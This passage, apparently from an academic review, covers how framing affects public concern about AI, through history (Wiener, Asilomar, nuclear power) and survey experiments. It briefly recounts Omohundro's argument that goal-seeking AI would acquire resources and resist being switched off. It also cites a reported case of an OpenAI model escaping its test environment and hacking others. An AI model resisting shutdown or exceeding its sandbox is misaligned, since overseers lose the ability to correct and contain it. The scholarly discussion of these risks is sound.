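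Turing's critics mostly argued about whether machines could think at all, which left little room to discuss how anyone would control one that did. In 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had listed things that no machine would ever do, such as writing a sonnet out of real emotion, and had complained that comparing minds to machines eroded religious belief. A Benedictine monk wrote to *The Times* to urge responsible scientists to distance themselves from Turing's research.

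### Wiener and Samuel

Nine years later, Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, made a more careful case in *Science*. His article, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), began with the public, which he thought was too calm. People assumed that a machine could produce only what somebody had put into it, and that its owners could therefore always step in and change what it did. Wiener blamed this confidence on a poor understanding of modern machines. He thought ignorance made people feel safe, whereas in the deficit model it makes them afraid.

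Wiener's counterexample was a draughts program written by Arthur Samuel of IBM. A simple draughts program chooses a move by adding up factors such as the number of pieces and how freely they can move, each multiplied by a weight. A learning program also stops playing from time to time to review its past games and calculate which weights would have best fitted the wins. After 10 to 20 hours of this, Samuel's program could beat him. He had chosen the factors but not the final weights, so he could not foresee its strategy. Samuel soon wrote a reply to Wiener.

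Wiener saw the danger in combining such a machine with speed. People control a machine by watching what it does and reacting, which takes time. A driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall even if the brakes work. Wiener granted that people might eventually understand everything a machine does, but perhaps not until long after it had finished. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, who has sound muscles but falls over because he can't sense where his body is. This early description of opacity came 16 years before Weizenbaum's chapter on incomprehensible programs.

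Wiener thought that slow human reactions mattered more because a machine would often not do exactly what its owners wanted. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output might bankrupt its owner with bottles he could not sell before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine that fought a nuclear war would have to learn from war games, since nobody could give it enough experience of real ones, and it might win on points while destroying the country. Wiener also retold "The Monkey's Paw", a story by W. W. Jacobs in which a father wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. He concluded that people who cannot interfere with a machine once it has started had better be sure that they have given it "the purpose which we really desire".

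In this argument, disaster requires both a wrong purpose and no chance to correct it. Owners can fix a badly stated purpose if they notice in time, and they don't need to interfere with a fast machine whose purpose is right.

Samuel replied in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* includes a passage in which he insisted that a machine "is not a genie", has no will, and puts out only what people have put in, apart from the occasional malfunction. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by the programmer's rules. He wrote that anyone who believes otherwise must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion.

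Samuel's point about the will weakens one part of Wiener's article. Wiener had compared machines to clever slaves and argued that complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together, which suggests a machine with wishes of its own. But the bottle factory bankrupts its owner by carrying out his instruction perfectly, which could happen even if Samuel is right that machines have no will.

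Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" may include aims that the person who set the machine's goal does not want. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) describes a later argument by the researcher Steve Omohundro that a system with almost any goal has reason to acquire resources and to protect itself, since it cannot reach the goal once switched off. Such aims would all follow from the goal a person had set, as Samuel said. His claim that programmers specify a machine's intentions in advance holds up less well, because developers now train AI systems whose inner workings nobody wrote.

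Wiener's concern about purposes is now standard. *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that some of his passages overlap strongly with modern arguments about AI risk. His point about speed is also still relevant, and Summer Yue's run to her computer is a small example. His comparison with slaves has held up worst, because it is open to Samuel's objection.

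Samuel never accepted Wiener's warnings. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man" and framed it as progress, a way to hand difficult problems over to machines. Two decades later, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" and his interest in the dangers almost paranoid. Yet he admitted that computers had outgrown the limits Wiener had assumed in a calmer 1952 paper, and that Wiener would have worried even more if he had foreseen this. Two uneventful decades were weak evidence against Wiener's fears, because few computers of the time could do much harm before a person noticed.

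Newspapers and magazines repeated the fear of machines more readily than Wiener's argument about them. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a cutting about Wiener headlined "Machines That Think Held Evil". Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, a feature for *Fortune*, listed the sorcerer's apprentice with Frankenstein's monster and the androids of science fiction as signs of an ancient dread. Wiener had used the same fable, about a boy who orders a broom to fetch water and cannot stop it, to explain a particular fault in how people give orders to machines. He told U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?* that the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness", which people can presumably correct.

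The warning did not lead to a moratorium, a set of rules or a sustained research effort. Burden et al. describe most thought about the problem before 2000 as extremely speculative. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that the first machine to surpass human intelligence would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Meeting that condition was itself a research problem, but researchers had no such machine to study. Wiener mainly urged people to use their imagination and not to assume that faster progress is always better, which gave engineers in 1960 little practical guidance.

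### How the story of nuclear power changed

Nuclear power had a large industry and a long run of news coverage, so sociologists could follow how the arguments about it changed. Gamson and Modigliani (1989), in *Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power*, examined American coverage from 1945 onwards in television news, news magazines, editorial cartoons and opinion columns. They treated a frame as the central idea of a "package", a set of arguments, images and catchphrases that belong together. They drew the packages from the public debate and then looked for them in coverage of important moments, such as a president's speech or an accident. These were the main ones:

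| Package | What nuclear power is about |
|---|---|
| Progress | Economic growth and a commitment to new technology |
| Energy independence | Freedom from foreign oil |
| Devil's bargain | Real benefits at a terrible price |
| Runaway | A force that people have released and cannot control |
| Public accountability | Companies that put profit before safety and escape scrutiny |
| Not cost-effective | A poor investment |
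| Soft paths | A wrong turn away from conservation and small-scale, renewable energy |

People who share a package can still disagree about whether to support the technology. Someone who sees a devil's bargain may vote either way, and someone who sees a runaway technology may conclude that it is too late to object. Gamson and Modigliani treated media coverage and public opinion as two parallel systems, each with its own ways of interpreting the subject. They used the coverage to help interpret the polls, a more modest aim than showing that journalists had changed people's minds.

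In the 1950s and early 1960s, the progress framing of nuclear power had little competition. Everybody knew that atomic energy could be dangerous, but they associated the danger with bombs. *Three Mile Island and the Ultimate Indivisibility of the Atom* describes how the contrast between a constructive "peaceful atom" and the destructive military one calmed people. A progress framing can therefore assign a danger to something else, in this case bombs, instead of just leaving it out.

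In October 1966 some of the fuel melted in the Fermi reactor near Detroit, but the national press paid little attention. Reporters probably had no familiar story in which a power station was the threat. Over the next decade, environmentalists, consumer campaigners such as Ralph Nader and a few engineers from inside the industry gave them several by attacking the safety, cost and secrecy of nuclear power. The industry and its allies in government responded that nuclear power would provide energy independence, an argument that became powerful after the oil embargo of 1973.

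Critics of nuclear power made some headway before any famous accident. According to Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*, a Harris poll earlier in the 1970s found three supporters of nuclear power for every opponent. By October 1978 the ratio was two to one, which means support among people who took a side had dropped from 75% to about 67%, still a comfortable majority. New arguments, rising costs and a general loss of trust in government and business may all have contributed to the drop.

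On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Big Think's *Going Nuclear* describes how people then came to interpret the news mainly in terms of public accountability and runaway technology. *Time* magazine put the plant on its cover with the words "Nuclear Nightmare". Reporters also began to look for construction flaws, incompetence and bad management at other plants. The accident thus affected which facts reached the public and how journalists presented them. Campaigners, who had previously had to describe a possible accident, could now point to a real one.

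*Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots*, a post on an effective altruism forum, says that the public became more worried about safety after the accident and successfully demanded tighter regulation. It advises people who work on AI policy to influence media coverage before an AI accident, because that coverage will shape the response. The contrast with the 1966 accident supports this. Both reactors partly melted and neither did much measurable harm outside the plant, but only the later accident became a national crisis. However, the two accidents also differed in ways unrelated to framing. The emergency at Three Mile Island lasted for days, and the governor advised pregnant women and young children nearby to leave.

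The explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in April 1986 killed about 30 people within months and spread radioactive fallout across Europe. After Three Mile Island, defenders of nuclear power could argue that the containment building had worked and the public had come to little harm. They could not say this about Chernobyl, although Western defenders replied that their own reactors were of a safer design. *Shifting public perceptions of nuclear risk* (1988) traces the connections between the level of fallout, government policies and public opinion, and calls the accident the largest "uncontrolled experiment" ever conducted in this field. No one can separate the effect of the fallout from that of official instructions about it, because people experienced both at once.

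Frames and accidents did not decide whether governments built reactors, either. The American nuclear industry had been declining since about 1971, well before the accident at Three Mile Island. Power in the United States was divided, the courts were independent and officials relied less on bureaucratic experts, so opponents had many ways to obstruct a plant and investors could not count on lasting political support. France also had a substantial anti-nuclear movement, but its central government had few rivals and relied on its own experts, and it kept building reactors.

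### Gene splicing becomes a problem of containment

In 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg of Stanford University joined DNA from a virus that might cause cancer to genes from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other researchers soon showed that bacteria could copy DNA from almost any organism. Some of the people best able to build an altered bacterium were the first to say that nobody knew whether one might escape and make people ill.

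In a letter to *Science* in July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists to voluntarily put off the gene-splicing experiments that looked most dangerous, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or inserting genes from animal viruses. They also proposed an international meeting to decide what to do next, so the warning gave readers a small, definite action and a date by which they might know more. Nautilus' *Will Humans Be Able to Control Computers That Are Smarter Than Us?* (2015) describes Berg as calling for a worldwide moratorium on all such experiments, but the letter covered only some types.

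The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. According to Nautilus, over 100 researchers from more than 12 countries attended, along with officials, reporters and lawyers. They argued over meals and late into the night, and on the last day they agreed that research should resume under strict conditions.

The participants reached agreement largely by asking what precautions each kind of experiment needed, rather than whether gene splicing as a whole was safe. They sorted experiments by estimated risk, from minimal to high, and tried to match the containment to the estimate. Moving genes between harmless bacteria that already exchange them in nature required little beyond ordinary good practice. Riskier work required airlocks, special ventilation and microbes too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The participants agreed to postpone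 a few experiments that seemed too dangerous for any containment then available.

Combining barriers lowers the risk quickly if they fail independently. For example, if microbes escape from one experiment in 1,000, and one escaped strain in 10,000 survives, then only one experiment in 10 million leaves a live strain outside the laboratory. The real probabilities were largely guesses, because nobody had done many of the experiments. But biologists could now look up what a planned experiment required, and some had a new problem to work on. The microbiologist Roy Curtiss, for example, set out to develop a strain of *E. coli* that would die outside the laboratory, and had one ready in 1976.

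This is an example of challenge framing. The danger was still the reason for the work, and the researchers present had the skills to reduce it. In appraisal theory's terms, their resources came close to matching the demands. They also wanted to get back to their experiments, so the solution they found suited them.

The US National Institutes of Health turned the principles into guidelines in 1976 and has revised them many times since. Researchers must still register certain experiments and get approval from a safety committee. Berg, who shared a Nobel Prize in 1980, later described this as proceeding "under a yellow light".

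Other biochemists wanted gene splicing stopped. Erwin Chargaff of Columbia University wrote to *Science* about the "awesome irreversibility" of what his colleagues were doing. Liebe Cavalieri, of the Sloan-Kettering Institute for Cancer Research, described possible catastrophes in *The New York Times* and suggested that the Nobel committee announce that it would never give a prize for such work. Nautilus places both articles before the moratorium, but they appeared in 1976, after the conference. Chargaff and Cavalieri both presented the research as a risk, but it continued.

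Nautilus concludes that the critics turned out to be wrong, and also that great care has prevented the disaster they predicted. The first conclusion depends on the danger having been small, but the second requires it to have been large. The best evidence that it was small is that the authorities relaxed many of the rules from the late 1970s, as safety tests produced results, and no epidemic followed. The original caution was not foolish, since nobody had those results in 1974. The lack of an epidemic also does not show that containment is reliable. In 2014 staff at US government laboratories found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a cardboard box, mishandled live anthrax and accidentally shipped a deadly strain of flu.

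The most common criticism of Asilomar is that it left out the social questions. The organisers limited the discussion to laboratory safety and set aside biological weapons, the genetic alteration of human beings and who would profit. Berg later defended this choice, saying that time was short and such uses were still speculative. Senator Edward Kennedy objected that scientists were making public policy in private. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months and asked a board of local citizens, mostly without scientific training, to review them. The board let the work go ahead with extra safeguards.

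The Cambridge case suggests that ordinary people could have taken part without stopping the research. It is less clear whether they could have done so at Asilomar, where reaching agreement in four days depended on a narrow agenda. Presenting a danger as a challenge tends to favour the parts that experts know how to work on. For example, biologists could design a weaker bacterium, but laboratory work could not settle who should decide about changing human genes.

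### What historical cases can show

Cases like these are good evidence of the order of events. The Harris polls show that support for nuclear power was already falling before Three Mile Island, so the accident cannot explain the whole decline. The cases also show who was involved and what they stood to gain. Samuel worked for a computer manufacturer, and the biologists at Asilomar were making rules for themselves. Sometimes a historian can trace how one event led to another, as when Berg's letter led to the conference and the conference led to the guidelines.

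Historians cannot establish what effect the challenge framing had in 1975, because they cannot know what the same biologists would have done if Chargaff had been the main speaker and they had heard only about the risk. Comparing the cases with each other does not solve the problem, because they differ in too many ways. A small community of scientists controlled gene splicing and could stop by agreement. Nuclear power involved large companies, public money and plants near people's homes. The machines that worried Wiener mostly did not exist yet. Any of these differences could explain the results even if the wording had no effect. France and the United States make a closer comparison, since both had the same technology and an active opposition, but it mainly shows the importance of political institutions.

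The choice of cases can also determine the conclusion. Nautilus uses gene splicing to ask whether anxiety about AI is simply the anxiety that every radical new technology provokes. A writer who chose leaded petrol or asbestos would reach the opposite conclusion, because doctors warned about both early on, industry reassured the public, and the doctors were right.

It is also hard to credit the challenge framing for the outcome at Asilomar, because the state of the science may have produced both the hopeful wording and the good result. Microbiologists had handled dangerous germs for decades and already knew a good deal about containing them, so they could honestly describe the new hazard as a problem they could work on. Wiener had no comparable knowledge to draw on in 1960. If the science does explain both, the same wording would achieve much less for a danger that nobody yet knows how to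 contain.

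## Experiments on how wording changes public concern about AI

Researchers cannot rerun the Asilomar conference with a more pessimistic main speaker, but they can randomly assign people to read different texts about AI and compare their answers. The groups differ only by chance before they read, so a large difference afterwards must come from the texts. Most of these experiments compare danger with good news, or one danger with another, but one comes close to comparing a risk framing with a challenge framing.

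### A fearful article and a hopeful one

Johanna Roniger ran that experiment for an unpublished master's dissertation at the University of Oxford. Roniger randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to four groups. Three each read a different article on existential risk from AI, and the fourth read nothing. All three articles explained that AI seemed to be advancing fast and that future systems might cause a catastrophe because people misused them or lost control of them. The fearful article covered only the danger, the hopeful one highlighted promising work to reduce it, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

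The hopeful article resembled a challenge framing because it described both the danger and people working on it. But it was more optimistic than a challenge framing has to be, since a writer can say that people may solve a problem without saying that the work is going well.

The fearful article raised risk perception most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. On a scale from 1 to 7, 9% of people who read the fearful article gave existential risk from AI the top score, compared with 2% of people who read nothing. Readers of the fearful article were also a third as likely as people who read nothing to give the lowest score. The results partly support the prediction that a challenge framing makes a danger look smaller, because readers of the hopeful article saw less risk than readers of the fearful one, but not less than people who had read nothing.

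Roniger also asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI, much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles raised support for this. Average support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the articles were not statistically significant. The article that raised risk perception least therefore did no worse than the others at increasing support for regulation.

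Efficacy and credibility help to explain this. Readers who felt more fear were more likely to support regulation, and the fearful article aroused more fear. But readers of the hopeful article had more faith that regulation would work and found the article more credible, and both were also associated with support. This fits Witte's fear-appeal model, in which people act on a danger only if they also believe a response would work. The fearful article's lower credibility also offset some of the effect that the fear it aroused had on risk perception.

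The fearful article raised support for a six-month pause in some AI development the most. Fear was associated with more support for a pause and hope with less, perhaps because people who expect researchers to deal with the danger see less need for one. Campaigners for a pause might therefore need a different article from campaigners for a new regulator.

Both the fearful and the hopeful article made people slightly more likely to say they would read about the risks or start a conversation about them in the next six months. The experiment did not test the prediction that challenge wording mainly engages people with the skills to help.

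The main weakness of the experiment is that Roniger wrote only one article of each kind. Random assignment makes it possible to conclude that one article had a larger effect than another, but not that fear or hope was the reason. The articles may also have differed in clarity or in the examples they used. Adding more readers would not solve this problem, because they would read the same articles. The solution is to write several texts of each kind. The FrameWorks Institute did something similar in its experiments on AI's social harms, writing three versions of each of two types of issue frame.

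Roniger tried to reduce the problem by asking readers what they had felt. But Roniger did not randomly assign people to feel afraid or to believe in regulation, and someone who already favoured regulation may have rated it as effective for that reason. Roniger also admits testing too many things without firm hypotheses, and would like others to check the findings.

Some other evidence suggests that hope depends on efficacy. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments in which messages about agreement among scientists raised support for AI. The messages worked more through hope when people thought that scientists could cooperate effectively, and more through changed beliefs when people doubted it. Because the experiments measured support for beneficial AI, they provide little evidence about concern.

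### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Critics often argue that warnings about existential risk from AI draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. Some add that this suits technology companies. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested what they call the distraction hypothesis in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in total, all Americans except for 1,500 Britons in the second experiment.

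Each participant saw either no headlines or five headlines with a few lines of text on one topic, which was existential risks, present harms or benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the writing quality would be similar across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

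The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 points in the third. In the first experiment, they also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause present harms by 0.18 points. Those ratings should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from present harms.

The only real hint of distraction came in the second experiment, where the rated impact of present harms fell by 0.42 on a ten-point scale. This drop narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. In the third and largest experiment, the rating rose by 0.11, too little to distinguish from zero. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses. If the headlines had no effect, about three of these would still look significant by chance at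 the usual 5% threshold.

In every group, people thought AI more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, yet they rated the impact of the two about equally. They were probably not weighing one against the other when they gave their ratings, since the ratings, taken literally, would mean that a catastrophe for humanity matters about as much as biased software and misinformation.

The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people care less about present harms. But they don't test whether it changes what editors print or what governments fund, which is a large part of what the critics fear. A person can rate every danger nine out of ten, while newspapers and parliaments have to choose between dangers because their space and time are limited.

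### Good news against bad news

In March 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT appeared, Bingaman and colleagues tested how framing affects support for AI in a nationally representative sample of 1,936 American adults. One group read a sentence with a "social progress" frame, in which AI could make people safer and solve many of the world's problems. A second group read a "Pandora's box" sentence, in which AI could "spell the end of humanity". A third group read both sentences, and a fourth read neither.

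On a scale from 0 to 4, average support for AI was 2.59 after the progress sentence and 2.41 after the Pandora's box sentence, a small difference (*d* = 0.17). People who read neither sentence averaged 2.50, which did not differ significantly from either figure. Pictures had no effect on their own but did in combination with the text. Support ranged from 2.70 among people who saw the progress sentence with pictures of Siri and Alexa to 2.22 among those who saw the Pandora's box sentence with villains from *Terminator* and *Avengers* films.

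An experiment published in *Science Communication* in 2025 used much longer texts and found larger effects. In May 2024 about 3,000 Americans read a definition of AI. Some then read a mock news article of roughly 400 words about either the benefits or the risks of AI for jobs, health care, public safety and education. Compared with the definition alone, the risk article lowered support for developing AI by 0.67 points on a seven-point scale, while the benefits article raised it by only 0.24.

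The risk article also raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 of a point, while the benefits article did not lower it. In addition, the risk article moved people 0.22 of a point away from the view that science can overcome almost any problem and towards the view that it replaces old problems with new ones. This matters to anyone who warns about AI to recruit help, because readers who lose faith in science have less reason to think that scientists can fix the problem.

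The researchers dropped anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. This removed impatient readers from the groups given an article but not from the group that read only the definition, so the groups may no longer have been fully comparable, and the effects could look larger or smaller than they were. The risk article was also mostly about everyday harms such as surveillance and children not learning to write, so the results are only indirect evidence of how people respond to warnings about existential risk.

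Other experiments found similar patterns. Among 862 Germans who read a news-style article, framing AI as progress raised trust in it. In an experiment on AI and the environment, bad news increased support for regulation and good news reduced it. Whether the messenger was a scientist or a journalist made little difference.

None of these experiments shows the effect of a challenge framing, because the progress texts left out the danger. The FrameWorks Institute comes closer to a challenge framing in its 2026 report, where it advises communicators to move away from "inevitable harms" and explain how people can design AI to reduce bias and serve the public.

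### Changing the style or changing the content

Many critics worry that describing AI with human words such as "think" and "decide" gives readers false ideas about it. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested this. Between January and May 2026, they gave Americans seven- or eight-page packets about either large language models (the technology behind chatbots) or the recommendation systems that suggest films and products. Each packet came in two versions with the same content but different wording. For example, some people read that nobody fully understands how the models "think", while others read that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them.

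After removing people who failed a reading test, the researchers had 718 participants in these four groups. They compared changes on 13 measures, including who is to blame when AI does harm, whether people might lose control of it and whether it will replace human workers. For 12 measures, the data supported the conclusion that human-like language made no difference, and the result for the other was unclear.

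A fifth group of 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts on catastrophic risks and severe social harms. Hou and colleagues included it to check that a single reading session could change anyone's views at all. After reading, people took a more negative view of AI's effect on society. The Bayes factor was 147,324, meaning the data were that many times more likely if there was an effect than if there was none. This measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the change in opinion.

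Readers of the Doomsday packet also became less confident that testing can make AI safe (Bayes factor about 37). If this result is sound, it fits the worry that an alarming text can undermine efficacy while raising concern. But it compares one group only with itself, and the researchers asked different questions about testing before and after the packet, in the same order for everyone. The later questions may simply have drawn more doubtful answers. Comparisons between the two styles of language do not have this problem, because every group answered the same sets of questions.

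The evidence was too weak to show whether the Doomsday packet changed people's views on losing control of AI. The group was small, and the questions asked before and after were again different.

The contrast between the packets suggests that a text's content matters more than its style. Replacing a risk framing with a challenge framing changes the content, so the weak effect of human-like language is no reason to expect a weak effect here.

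### Jobs, children and extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which dangers would move people to act. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four messages picked at random, and chose the most and least compelling of the four. On average, each person judged each message about three times.

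Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth out of six. Scores varied least among the messages about children, which suggests that the theme does well however a campaigner words it. For both jobs and children, messages that stressed the risk did better than those that told a story or stressed how many people agreed.

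MaxDiff prevents people from calling everything important, but it measures only relative appeal, so a message's score doesn't show how many people it would persuade. Trippenbach and colleagues also didn't observe anyone signing a petition. In their focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw losing one as a political matter, and often thought it was their own responsibility to retrain. The survey's highest-scoring theme may therefore be a poor one for mobilising people.

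With only three messages per theme, a single bad message can lower the average. One mental health message described an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Without it, the theme's score rose to about zero, meaning people picked the other two as best and worst about equally often. A different set of three messages on existential risk might also have scored higher.

People can rank extinction last without dismissing it. When a survey asked Americans why they disagreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, the most common reason, given by 36% of those who disagreed, was that other problems mattered more. Only 23% said that AI would not cause extinction. People may also rank extinction low because it seems distant from their daily lives. In a national survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 48.6%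 considered AI very or extremely risky for society, but only 34.7% considered it that risky for the average American.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends that campaigners for safety rules combine several themes in a particular order. It is based on focus groups in July and August 2026 with conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about what they heard. According to Engagious, the most persuasive case starts with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, moves to emerging ones, such as an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others, and ends with future catastrophes. This order could plausibly make a remote danger feel closer. But focus groups are small, and only a randomised test against the reverse order could show that the order matters.

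### Ten arguments and a decoy

People can also read an argument for existential risk and barely change their minds. In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?*, AI Impacts, a small research organisation that studies the future of AI, described four informal polls of about 570 Americans. Each person estimated how likely very advanced AI was to wipe out humanity or leave it largely powerless, read one argument, then estimated again. Ten of the arguments came from AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. The eleventh was a decoy that claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to music production, but the pollsters introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity.

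In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The real arguments raised the average estimate by only about 1.3 percentage points, from about 24%. People gave lower estimates when they answered with a row of buttons, perhaps because buttons marked "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem normal. They changed their answers more often with a slider, which is hard to set to the same number twice.

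The decoy was the third least effective argument at raising estimates, yet readers rated it the third most compelling. Tests that ask people to judge messages, including MaxDiff, may therefore not predict how those messages affect people's beliefs.

The most effective arguments were about familiar human processes getting out of control, such as dangerous tools and the speed of change. Arguments about AI as a new kind of agent with its own goals were less effective. An appeal to expert opinion was the least effective, and the argument from opacity ("black boxes") was also among the weakest, although opacity is what worries Amodei. There were only about 45 people per argument, so a second poll could easily produce a different order.

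In the first of the four polls, 21 of the 40 participants lowered their estimates, often after calling the argument fairly compelling, and only 7 raised them. Each argument had counterarguments printed below it. When the pollsters removed these, estimates rose on average. This compares separate small polls, so it is only suggestive, but it fits Amsalem and Zoizner's finding that framing effects are small when people see competing frames.

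### A lecture at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what the audience thought before and after a public event at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. The speaker was Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He talked for about 13 minutes, then spent 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher, who raised common objections for him to answer. Another 13 minutes of audience questions followed.

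The survey asked how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that companies went ahead largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both before and after the event. Their mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. A third gave a higher answer afterward, 7% gave a lower one, and the rest gave the same answer. Agreement that the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%.

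The rise was largest among newcomers, the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject. They raised their estimates by 12 percentage points on average, and none lowered theirs. Estimates rose by 10 points among people with moderate knowledge and by 3 among those who had heard a great deal. Of the ten self-described experts, eight did not change their estimates and two lowered them. The groups had started from similar estimates, so the newcomers were not just catching up. The most likely explanation is that the arguments were new to them, though they may also have been more inclined to defer to a confident speaker.

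This was not a controlled experiment, so nobody knows how much estimates would have changed after an evening on another aspect of AI or a talk by a sceptic. The attendees had chosen to come to an event about a book with an alarming title, and their average estimate was already about 50% before it began. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If some of them left because they were unconvinced, the figures overstate the event's effect. Soares was also reporting on the success of his own talk, although the survey was anonymous and the paper discusses most of these problems. The results are evidence that estimates can change noticeably among interested newcomers after an hour of argument, but they provide little evidence about the wider public or any particular framing.

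### Why the results seem to conflict

Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about extinction raise concern about extinction, while Trippenbach and colleagues found that such messages have the least appeal. Both findings can be true. Suppose that a message about extinction persuades 3 people in 100 to sign a petition, while messages about jobs and children each persuade 5. The extinction message would appear effective in an experiment that compares it with no message, but would rank last in a survey that makes people choose between the three.

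The table groups the main results by what the researchers measured.

| Outcome | Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived existential risk | Roniger | Three articles against none | Fearful article raised it most, hopeful least |
| | Hoes and Gilardi | Existential headlines against none | Capability rating up 0.25 to 0.28 on a 5-point scale |
| | AI Impacts | Before and after one argument | Up about 1.3 percentage points |
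| | Kestin and Soares | Before and after a lecture, no control group | Up 6.4 percentage points |
| Concern about present harms | Hoes and Gilardi | Existential headlines against none | No consistent change |
| View of AI's effect on society | Hou and colleagues | Before and after the Doomsday packet | More negative |
| Support for AI | Bingaman and colleagues | Progress sentence against Pandora's box sentence | Higher after progress (*d* = 0.17) |
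| | Mock news experiment (2025) | Risk article against definition only | Down 0.67 on a 7-point scale |
| Support for regulation | Roniger | Three articles against none | Up after all three, no significant difference between them |
| | Mock news experiment (2025) | Risk article against definition only | Up 0.21 on a 7-point scale |
| Support for a pause | Roniger | Three articles against none | Fearful article had the strongest effect |
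| Intention to read or talk about the risk | Roniger | Three articles against none | Slightly up after the fearful and hopeful articles |
| Relative appeal of messages | Trippenbach and colleagues | Six themes against each other | Jobs first, existential risk last |

Researchers also differ in how they measure a change in concern. In a small pilot study, Noah Wilson gave people a three-minute explanation of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Afterwards, 52% counted as moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks. AI Impacts found that only 20% raised their probability estimates after reading an argument. The two studies used different texts and also asked people different kinds of questions. Someone who reports more concern may be giving a polite answer to the person who just showed them a worrying article, and may still give the same probability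 as before.

Concern and support for a policy also do not always change together, as Roniger's experiment showed. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found the same on other subjects in *The As-If Machine*. They built an AI system that helps people write a story about their own lives after some event. One experiment, with 1,007 Americans, was about cuts to research funding, and those who used the system on that subject wrote about waiting 14 months for a medical specialist because of the cuts. Another, with 894 participants, was about a cyberattack on satellites. Other participants read a story by an expert or used the system to write about something unrelated.

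Compared with the expert's story, the personal one made the danger feel closer by a similar amount in both experiments, 0.36 and 0.38 of a standard deviation. But it raised support for policy by 0.16 of a standard deviation for research funding and 0.54 for satellite security. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger effect on satellite security because it is less politically divisive. They also measured support with better questions in the second experiment, which may account for some of the difference. A campaigner who makes the danger from AI feel close therefore cannot assume that support for regulation will rise by the same amount. As at Harvard, people who knew little about a subject tended to change their views more.

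### How long the effects last

Almost all of these results come from questions that people answered immediately after reading or listening. In 2021, Bingaman and colleagues called for tests of whether framing effects on views of AI last, and Hou and colleagues still list longer exposure as future research. Roniger asked people what they intended to do in the next six months, but stated intentions are weak evidence of what people later did.

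Lasting effects could be smaller or larger than the immediate ones. A reader may forget an article within days or hear the opposite case from a friend. But people who follow the news see the same frames hundreds of times, and small shifts could add up. Trippenbach and colleagues report that in various polls about 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI, and that this share held steady despite three years of prominent warnings. They also found that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low. These findings suggest that the effects of single messages had not accumulated much by late 2025, although reassuring messages and useful products may have offset the warnings.

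## Studies of AI as a personal challenge or threat

Experiments on public concern about AI seldom measure whether it feels like a challenge or a threat to people. Psychologists have asked students and employees about this, but mostly in relation to their own jobs or careers. Their studies test appraisal theory more directly than the framing experiments do, though the danger they examine is much smaller.

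### One memory task, described in three ways

Chen and Qu ran a memory experiment with 97 students in Singapore, 60 of them women. Each student saw a string of digits and typed it back in order, and after each success the next string was one digit longer. The score was the longest string a student got right. Everyone did the task once and then learned that it had been practice for the real test.

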